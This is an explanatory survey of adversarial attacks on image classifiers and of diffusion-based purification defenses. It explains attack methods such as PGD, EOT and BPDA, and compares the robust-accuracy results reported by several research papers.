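# Diffusion purification and denoised smoothing as defenses against adversarial examples

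## Adversarial examples, diffusion models and two kinds of defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a cat picture by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier labels it a truck. Two defenses put a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, in front of an unmodified classifier. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image, removes the noise with the diffusion model and classifies the result. Denoised smoothing does this to many copies of the image, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common label. A theorem guarantees that this label cannot change while the alteration stays below a stated size. The two defenses share most of their parts, but different kinds of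 evidence support them.

### Perturbation budgets

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the common definition that x′ is an adversarial example for an image x if the distance between the two is small and the classifier's label for x′ differs from the true label. The distance is measured with a norm, which gives the size of the change from x to x′. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the norm the test specifies.

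On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color pictures in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. That is eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or about 3% of the range. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it is 4/255. The large evaluation in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

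These norms permit very different changes. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), so a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget can instead move a single value by half its range, if the others stay fixed. A robustness figure without its norm and budget therefore means very little. Even at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, modern undefended classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy, according to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022).

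### How attacks work

Most tests assume a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier and the defense fully, including their weights. If the defense draws random numbers when it runs, this attacker knows their distribution but not the values drawn. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, choose the white-box setting because it is the hardest for the defender.

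The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value which direction of change hurts the classifier. The attacker then takes a small step that way, pulls the image back inside the budget if the step has carried it out, and repeats. In the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

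x ← Π( x + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)) )

where L is the loss for the true label y, η is the step size and Π is the projection back onto the permitted images. A single step of size ε gives the older and weaker fast gradient sign method.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This gave them some reason to trust PGD, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But PGD needs a useful gradient, and a badly chosen loss can fail to provide one. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and the attack makes no progress. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's collection kept 89.48% accuracy against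 a PGD variant with that loss, but 0% against a variant whose loss does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, using the classifier's output scores but no gradients. The classifier is counted as wrong on an image if any of the four finds an adversarial example for it. AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 non-random models from published defenses. For 13 of them, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Researchers still run AutoAttack routinely, as in *Reducing information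 dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for a new defense, to be supplemented by an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defense.

Adaptive attacks matter most when the defense interferes with gradients. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and trace it to randomness, to operations without a usable derivative, and to computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They found it in seven of the nine defenses they examined from one 2018 conference.

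Randomness is a problem for the attacker because the gradient from one run of the defense applies only to that run's random numbers. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs, so that the attacker raises the expected loss. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT for physical objects that may be photographed from any angle; a classifier labeled the paper's 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same averaging works on defenses that transform the image at random. One such defense resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced the defense's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

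Athalye and colleagues invented backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for operations without a usable derivative. Suppose a defense g cleans the image before it reaches the classifier f. A good cleaner returns something close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, so its derivative should resemble that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass but skips g on the backward pass, using the classifier's gradient at g(x) as the gradient for x. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more of them, but it usually still succeeds.

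### Upper and lower bounds

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on true robustness. If half the test images survive the attack, at most half are truly safe, because a better attack can only lower that number. This kind of evidence is called empirical robustness. Certified robustness rests on a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label, whatever the attack. The share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on true robustness, since an image without a proof may still be safe.

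Croce and Hein's evaluation includes a model with both bounds, a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and the classifier's designers had proved an accuracy of at least 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy is within that 0.64-point range. Digits are an easy case, however, and Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defenses could not yet compete with the best measured robustness for larger perturbations on CIFAR-10.

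A theorem about classifiers under Gaussian noise gives lower bounds on the robust accuracy of denoised smoothing in the ℓ2 norm, while diffusion purification has only upper bounds.

### Adversarial training and the first purifiers

The best measured robustness at that time came from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues framed as a contest between two optimizations:

min over weights θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

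The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the altered versions. The first CIFAR-10 model trained this way reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks the group tried, far below the 90-odd percent an ordinary classifier reaches on unaltered images. But Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the claimed figure, and AutoAttack later lowered the reported accuracy of one of the group's models by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

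Adversarial training requires choosing in advance which attack will generate the training examples, as Lee and Kim point out. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) notes that most versions protect only against the attack they trained on, and that the method usually takes more computation than standard training. Anyone who already has a good classifier must also retrain it.

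Purification was meant to avoid all this by repairing the input. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) hypothesized that adversarial examples work because they lie in regions where the training data has very low probability, so the classifier has never learned what to do there. They tested this with a PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to any image by predicting each pixel value from the preceding ones. Adversarial images typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than normal images. Their defense goes through the image value by value, replaces each with the most likely value within a small distance, and then passes the result to the unchanged classifier. The procedure uses no information about the classifier or the attack. On CIFAR-10, they reported that accuracy against the strongest attack they tried rose from 32% to 70%.

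They observed that random noise also pushed images into low-probability regions, but without reducing the classifier's accuracy by a comparable amount. This weakens the hypothesis, because low probability alone does not explain the errors.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short random vector z into an image. To clean an input x, the defense searches by gradient descent for the z that makes G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues presented this as a defense for any classifier against any attack, and considered it an advantage that the search would make gradient-based attacks difficult.

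Much of PixelDefend's protection turned out to come from that difficulty. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed attacks through the whole pipeline because the gradients vanish and the attack takes too much computation. Athalye and colleagues got around these obstacles with BPDA. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, their attack reduced accuracy with an ordinary classifier to 9%, compared with the 46% the paper had claimed. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than that classifier had alone.

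Defense-GAN held up better, partly because its optimizer happened to be imprecise. Athalye and colleagues first searched for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs and found one every time, with perturbations about one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier requires. A perfect purifier would leave these images unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them. Defense-GAN's search is imperfect, and its errors moved the images away from where the attacker had put them. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of MNIST images, leaving 55% accuracy on a dataset where robustness is easy to achieve.

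Purifiers built on energy-based models, another family of generative models, did no better. One of these, JEM-10, had a published robust accuracy of 47.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein measured 9.9%, using adversarial examples computed on a related model in which randomness played little part.

Nie and colleagues attribute purification's weak record to the generative models, citing GANs that miss parts of the data, energy-based models that produce poor images, and too little randomness. If so, better models should make better purifiers. The Defense-GAN result is a reason for caution, because an image that is likely under a generative model can still be misclassified.

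### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual destruction of an image by noise. The destruction, or forward process, needs no learning. To reach step t from a clean image x, one computes

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1−α_t) · noise

where the noise is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian distribution for every pixel value, and α_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps and pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. Under their schedule, an image at step 100 keeps about 95% of its original contrast and carries noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 amounts to 0.063 on that doubled scale, so the noise is already some five times larger than anything the attacker could do to a single value, while the picture remains recognizable. At step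 1,000 practically nothing of the picture is left.

Training is simple to state. Take a clean image, pick a step t at random, add the noise, show the network the result together with t, and penalize the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise that went in. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image, because one can rearrange the forward formula:

estimate of x = ( x_t − √(1−α_t) · predicted noise ) / √α_t

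Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. The prediction that minimizes the squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each is, so at high noise levels the estimate is a blend of them.

The same network also supplies what the literature calls the score. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, define it as the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, ∇ₓ log p(x). It is an arrow at every point in the space of images, pointing in the direction in which images become likelier fastest. Learning it from clean images alone goes badly. Real pictures fill only a thin sliver of the space of all possible pixel arrays; away from the sliver there is no data to learn from, and the score is not even well defined. Noise spreads the data over the whole space and cures both problems, which is why the model learns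 a separate score for each noise level. The link to noise prediction is direct, and *An explicit formulation of the learned noise predictor* (2025) works it out through the averaging just described:

score at x_t = − (average noise given x_t) / √(1−α_t)

To move toward likelier images is, up to a scale factor, to subtract the predicted noise.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and working backwards. Each step removes a little of the predicted noise and, in the usual version, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) generalizes this by showing that the noising process can be run in reverse if the score is known at every noise level. The reverse process can also start partway through. DiffPure, the defense that Nie and colleagues built, does this with a noised copy of the suspect image.

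## How diffusion purification cleans an image

### The procedure

DiffPure measures progress through the diffusion process on a continuous clock that runs from t = 0, the image as received, to t = 1, pure noise. Step 100 of a 1,000-step model is t = 0.1. The defender chooses a noise level t* in advance. Given a suspect image x_a, the defense jumps straight to that level with the forward formula given earlier, putting x_a in place of the clean image. On the continuous clock, the α in that formula is

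α(t) = exp( −∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds )

Here β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise at time s. Nie and colleagues use a rate that rises linearly but do not give its end points. The calculations below assume the usual values, 0.1 and 20, which match the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues.

The defense then solves the reverse equation from t* back to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) [ x + 2 s(x, t) ] dt + √β(t) dw

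where s is the network's estimate of the score, dw is an infinitesimal draw of fresh noise, and time runs backward. In practice a solver takes small steps of length h:

x ← x + ½ β(t) h · [ x + 2 s(x, t) ] + √(β(t) h) · fresh noise

The x in the brackets restores the contrast that noising removed. The score term moves the image toward more probable images, and the fresh noise adds the right amount of randomness for the next lower noise level. With a step size of h = 0.001, starting from a noise level of 0.1 takes 100 steps, each running the network once. Making the step size ten times smaller barely changed the robust accuracy.

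Finally, the ordinary classifier labels the result, x̂(0). Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs to be trained specifically for this defense. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Nie and colleagues used diffusion models that other groups had trained to generate images. Both the noising and the denoising are random, so two purifications of the same image differ slightly and may get different labels.

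### What the two theorems prove

Nie and colleagues support the method with a theorem about convergence and another about distance. The convergence theorem compares the distribution p of clean images with the distribution q of attacked ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only if they are identical. As noise accumulates,

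d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½ β(t) · F(p_t, q_t) ≤ 0

where F is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. The divergence therefore shrinks until the distributions coincide, and some t* brings it below any threshold one cares to name.

The theorem does not establish how large t* is, or whether a recognizable picture is left by then. It also holds for any two distributions, so enough noise makes even pictures of cats and pictures of trucks indistinguishable. The theorem also concerns whole populations of images rather than individual ones. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and an attacker could turn every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat. The attacked and clean distributions would be identical before any noise was added, but every label would be wrong. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that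 the theorem does not guarantee that an individual purified image belongs to the same class as the original.

The distance theorem does concern single images. If δ is the attacker's perturbation and x the clean image, then with high probability

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C + γ · S

Here γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, C depends on the number of pixel values and the desired probability, and S is twice the largest length the score can have. The last two terms grow with t*, which is the formal reason to keep the noise low.

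The bound is very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and 95% probability, γ is about 0.055 and C is about 81, so the middle term alone is 27.5. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is an error of 0.5 per value on a scale from −1 to 1, or a quarter of the range from black to white. The bound is also never smaller than ‖δ‖, the distance between the attacked image and the clean one before purification, so it does not guarantee that purification removes any of the perturbation. Even a tight bound would not guarantee the correct label, since the attacked image is also very close to the clean one and is still misclassified.

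### How much of the attack the noise hides

The intuition behind DiffPure is that noise "washes out" the perturbation, which is true for any single pixel value. At t* = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.322, more than five times the size of a perturbation of 8/255, which shrinks to 0.059 along with the contrast.

But the attacker moves all 3,072 values in a coordinated pattern, whose Euclidean length is 0.059 × √3072, or about 3.3. Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of only 0.322 along any single direction, so the perturbation is about ten standard deviations long. An observer who had the clean image and knew the perturbation's direction could tell the noised attacked image from the noised clean one with less than one error in a million.

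The diffusion model cannot run this test because it has no clean image for comparison and real images also vary along that direction. The calculation shows only that the information survives the noise. This matters because a white-box attacker deliberately chooses a direction to which the purifier and classifier together are sensitive.

Hiding the perturbation completely would take far more noise. These figures are for a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 on every value:

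| t* | Contrast kept | Noise (standard deviation) | Length of perturbation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 0.17 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 0.58 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 0.96 | 1.0 |

By t* = 0.5 little of the picture is left, so the model would have to generate much of its output from scratch. The problem is worse for larger images, because the length of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels while the noise along any one direction does not. For ImageNet at 4/255 and t* = 0.15, the perturbation is more than 20 times as long as the noise's standard deviation along one direction.

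### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images per dataset with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 runs of the defense. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, DiffPure achieved 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same architecture, without extra training data, reached 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy ranged from 40.93% to 44.39% across three classifiers, three to eight points higher than adversarial training. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the two approaches performed about equally well. Stronger attacks later reduced DiffPure's 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.84%.

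A comparison with older purifiers gives some evidence on whether better generative models make better purifiers. On photographs of faces, a classifier detecting eyeglasses kept 75.00% accuracy under attack with the best GAN-based purifier and 90.63% with DiffPure. For detecting smiles, the figures were 40.40% and 59.12%. However, these tests used BPDA with EOT, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy against BPDA with EOT, eleven points more than against AutoAttack.

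DiffPure's lead was largest against attacks that the competing defense had not been trained on. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1 for ℓ2. The last column covers StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Perceptual adversarial training is a variant of adversarial training designed to handle unfamiliar attacks.

| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv |
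|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.125 | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

The DiffPure results in this table use a single noise level, t*. Elsewhere Nie and colleagues adjusted t* to the threat, using 0.1 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 for ℓ2 attacks, 0.15 for ImageNet and up to 0.5 for faces with a budget of 16/255. The method can therefore be used without knowing the attack, but its best settings depend on the attack. As t* increased, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Drawing t* at random from a narrow range around 0.1 gave 72.14%, but results varied too much between runs for this to count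 as an improvement.

One further experiment changed only the way back from t* to 0. A diffusion model can also denoise deterministically, by solving

dx = −½ β(t) [ x + s(x, t) ] dt

which adds no fresh noise and gives the score half the weight. With the same network and the same t*, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, although the initial noising was still random. Nie and colleagues put this down to the loss of randomness. If so, much of the original figure did not come from the model's knowledge of what clean images look like.

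### Guidance by the input

DiffPure has to trade removal of the attack against loss of the picture, and most later designs try to soften that trade-off. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, did it by pulling the image back toward the input during denoising. Their defense, GDMP, shifts each reverse step by

−s · Σ · ∇D( x_t, x_a,t )

where x_a,t is the input noised to the same level, D is a measure of the difference between the two images, Σ is the variance of the step and s sets the strength. The input is close to the clean image, so staying near it preserves the content. Too strong a pull would restore the perturbation as well, so GDMP guides firmly while the noise is high and only weakly toward the end. It also replaces one heavy purification with several light ones, such as four rounds of 36 steps.

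GDMP's main reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, 90.10%, was measured against PGD attacks on the classifier alone, by an attacker who does not know about the purifier. Against BPDA and EOT, its accuracy was 79.57%. DiffPure does about as well as GDMP when the attacker does not know about the purifier. Its accuracy on AutoAttack examples computed without the purifier was 89.58%, about the same as its clean accuracy.

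The guidance itself added little, raising the result from 88.74% to 90.10%. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that Lee and Kim later tested three kinds of guidance against attacks whose gradients passed through the purifier, and found GDMP most robust without any guidance. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to guidance pulling the perturbation back into the image.

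### Starting from pure noise

*MimicDiffusion* (Song and Lai, 2023) generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. If it measured the squared distance between the two images, the gradient would contain the perturbation. It instead uses the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, whose gradient at each pixel value is only a sign, +1 or −1. Wherever the emerging image differs from the clean one by more than the attacker's perturbation limit, the attacked and clean images give the same sign, so the perturbation has no influence there.

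That argument fails once the emerging image gets close to the input. Song and Lai therefore apply the guide only in the middle of the process, when between 50% and 20% of the time remains, and add a second guide that compares enlarged copies of the two images. They say enlargement increases the distance between the images. But they enlarge with bicubic interpolation, which is linear, so it keeps the perturbation along with the rest of the image.

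Song and Lai reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, against 93.32% clean accuracy. A loss of less than one point should raise suspicion, and the design offers an explanation. The input affects the output only through signs, and a sign does not change when its argument moves a little. The exact gradient of the output with respect to the input is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives a gradient-based attack no direction to move in. Athalye and colleagues described this kind of obfuscation. Song and Lai's comparison of distances fits this reading. Accuracy was 57.07% with the squared distance, which has a usable derivative, and rose to 89.10% with ℓ1. Accuracy was still 92.00% under BPDA with EOT, which does not need the exact gradient. That is some evidence in the design's favor, although the same attack also overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

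### One-step purifiers

Other groups worked on making denoising faster. A consistency model is a network trained to go from any point on the denoising path directly to the clean image, which replaces a hundred steps with one. Developers usually build these models by distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the results of an existing diffusion model.

In *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) add adversarial perturbations to this training. They compress each image with an autoencoder, find a perturbation of the compressed version that fools a classifier, mix it with the Gaussian noise, and train the network to remove both. At test time, the network also receives an outline of the input from a fixed edge detector, which helps it keep shapes in place. The paper reports a purification time of 0.1 seconds and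 74.19% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Its formula for the adversarial noise maximizes the loss of the classifier without the purifier. If the 74.19% comes from an attack on the classifier alone, it should be compared with GDMP's 90.10%, not DiffPure's 40.93%.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, keep this plan but change how the perturbation enters the training. The perturbation's weight rises from zero at the clean end of the path to its weight in a noised attacked image at the other end, so the path leads from attacked inputs to clean outputs. They also combine outlines at several scales. On CIFAR-10 they report 58.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure in their table, and 59.4% against ℓ2 attacks, slightly below DiffPure's 60.8%. Purification takes about 0.2 seconds.

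Both designs lose some of purification's original appeal because training them requires a classifier and an attack. But they should be easier to test properly, since an attacker can compute exact gradients much more easily through one step than through a hundred.

### Changing the amount of noise

A fixed t* adds the same amount of noise to every image, so clean images lose detail unnecessarily. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* adjusts the amount for each image. However, a white-box attacker knows the rule that sets this amount and can search for perturbations that keep it low.

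Nguyen and colleagues went the other way and used much more noise. On CIFAR-10 their defense, NADD, adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 to an image at full contrast. The equivalent figure for DiffPure at t* = 0.1 is 0.34. Noise that heavy really does bury the perturbation, whose length falls to about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it buries the picture too. NADD recovers the picture from the input. Each reverse step produces

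new image = (1 − w) · (the diffusion model's step) + w · (input + u)

where u is a short random displacement. Its length is between a lower and an upper limit, so the target lies in a ring around the input, close enough to keep the content but not identical. The pull stops at a cut-off late in the process, and the diffusion model finishes alone. NADD also injects extra noise during the reverse steps.

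With the published settings, this is less of a departure than it sounds. Until the cut-off, w stays above roughly 0.85, so each step replaces most of the current image with the input, including its perturbation. The displacement u is at most 1.0 long, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can be 1.74 long. By this arithmetic, most of the cleaning has to happen after the cut-off, at a noise level of about 0.6. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy was close to zero when the pull continued to the end, which is consistent with this. But they also found that heavier initial noise improved robustness up to a point, which the arithmetic does not explain.

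Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients when attacking NADD because its reverse process is short. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 59.52% under PGD plus EOT, 71.09% under AutoAttack and 85.24% under BPDA plus EOT. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness, so the lowest figure is the most informative. It is higher than the 55.82% they list for the best earlier diffusion purifier, but below the 66.01% of an adversarially trained classifier under PGD. They base their claim to a record on ImageNet, where NADD kept 44.23% under AutoAttack and the previous best purifier kept 42.15%. None of the three attacks targets NADD's pull toward the input, and they leave attacks tailored to NADD to future research.

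### Running costs

On an NVIDIA V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, the CIFAR-10 classifier alone took 0.055 seconds per image. Adding DiffPure at t* = 0.1 raised this to 10.56 seconds, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 took 17.14 seconds. The time grows in proportion to t*. Nie and colleagues concluded that the method was unsuitable for real-time use.

Newer hardware and shorter reverse processes have reduced the delay. On an H100, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure and 1.08 seconds for NADD. Lee and Kim's purifier, which repeats the process eight times, took 46.98 seconds.

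Attacking a purifier takes far more compute than running it, because each attack step runs the defense many times. Wang and colleagues needed two and a half days on eight A100 processors to run BPDA with EOT on the CIFAR-10 test set, or nearly three processor-minutes per image. Most of these papers therefore report robust accuracy on only 512 images. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, which is as large as NADD's lead on ImageNet.

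## Computing gradients through the purifier

DiffPure's original robust accuracy of 70.64% depended on how Nie and colleagues computed the gradients for their attack. A white-box attacker needs the gradient to know how each input pixel affects the classifier's loss after purification. If the gradient is inaccurate, the attack fails on images that a better attack would cause the classifier to mislabel, and the defense looks stronger than it is.

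### A long, random chain

At its usual CIFAR-10 noise level of 0.1, DiffPure runs its network 100 times in a row. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input is

∇ₓL = √α(t*) · J₁₀₀ᵀ ⋯ J₂ᵀ J₁ᵀ · ∇L( x̂(0) )

where J₁₀₀ holds the derivatives of the first denoising step and J₁ those of the last. For a step of length h,

J = (1 + ½βh) · I + βh · ∂s/∂x

where I is the identity matrix and ∂s/∂x is the derivative of the network's score estimate. The fresh noise is simply added in each step, so it does not appear in J. It does change the images at which later derivatives have to be evaluated.

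*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes two difficulties in computing this product. Each network has tens of layers, so the whole chain has thousands, and the gradient can vanish or explode. Ordinary backpropagation also stores every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass has used them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB. At that rate, DiffPure's 100 steps would need about 200 GB.

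Randomness in the purifier multiplies the computation because the attacker has to average gradients over many runs. Lee and Kim's standard attack makes 200 updates to each image and averages 20 runs of the defense for each update, so it purifies each image 4,000 times. Even with only 30 network calls per purification, one such experiment takes almost ten days on an A100 GPU.

### Replacing the purifier with the identity

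BPDA replaces the whole product with the identity matrix. This takes little compute and worked well against PixelDefend, but it works badly against diffusion purifiers.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compared how different purifiers change a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression left it nearly unchanged, but diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes. The researchers concluded that the identity function is a poor model of a diffusion purifier.

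BPDA relies on the purifier's derivative being close to the identity, but outputs that are close to the inputs don't guarantee this. For example, if a purifier maps every slightly altered version of a picture to the same clean picture, its output is always close to its input, but its derivative is zero in every direction an attacker could use. BPDA's approximation therefore gets worse as the purifier gets better at removing small changes.

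The study also measured how much the approximation weakens the attack. The attacker optimized 500 ImageNet images against a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and then tried them unchanged on other purifiers. Images optimized with BPDA and EOT fooled the classifier behind DiffPure 15.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for images optimized with the true derivative of the three-step purifier. For a simple averaging filter, the rates were much closer, at 77.6% and 94.2%. The set-up was otherwise the same for both gradients, so the comparison between them is fair, but the attacks never used DiffPure's own gradients and so do not measure its white-box robustness.

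### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. For a deterministic process dx/dt = f(x, t), write a(t) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time t. It obeys

da/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ a

The solver starts from the gradient at the purified image and works backward to the gradient at the noised image. It reconstructs the intermediate images as it goes instead of storing them, so memory use stays low however many steps there are. For a random process, it must also reuse the noise from the forward pass.

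In theory, this gives the exact gradient of the continuous process. But a numerical solver makes small errors, so the reconstructed images can drift from the ones the defense produced, and the derivatives are then evaluated at the wrong images.

Lee and Kim tested this on a deterministic version of DiffPure with ten denoising steps, which is short enough for ordinary backpropagation. Robust accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the exact one. Nothing else differed, so the adjoint method missed about half of the attacks that succeeded with the exact gradient. Its error seems to depend heavily on the set-up, because Nie and colleagues had measured 39.86% robust accuracy for a deterministic version against AutoAttack.

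A poor gradient can even make a harmful defense look useful. SODEF, a defense that uses a differential equation but no diffusion model, had 57.76% robust accuracy when AutoAttack used adjoint gradients, compared with 53.69% for the classifier alone. With exact gradients, SODEF's accuracy fell to 49.28%, below the classifier's.

### A shorter surrogate

For purifiers with many steps, Lee and Kim instead attacked a shorter version. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates through this surrogate, updates the image, and finally tests the result on the full defense. The gradient is exact for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the full purifier.

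The test used 512 CIFAR-10 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and DiffPure's usual 100 steps. The table shows the defense's robust accuracy against each kind of gradient.

| Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack's backward pass | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | none | 81.45% |
| Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |

Even a four-step surrogate beat the adjoint method. Finer surrogates did better still, although at a noise level of 0.2, adding steps sometimes weakened the attack.

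To compute gradients through GDMP, the purifier that pulls the image toward the input, Lee and Kim approximated its four rounds of 36 denoising steps with four rounds of six. Robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. They could also test ADP, an older purifier with at most eight steps, without any approximation. Its robust accuracy fell from 66.91% to 33.48%.

The better gradients changed several conclusions about design. Under BPDA, GDMP's accuracy was about 75% whether it used no guidance, guidance by squared distance or guidance by a measure of structural similarity. With surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with squared distance and 6.88% with structural similarity, so guidance in fact made GDMP less robust.

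Nie and colleagues found that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. When Lee and Kim repeated the test with a five-step purifier, one adversarially trained classifier became less robust. Its robust accuracy fell from 69.03% without the purifier to 58.24% with a noise level of 0.1 and 52.97% with a noise level of 0.2.

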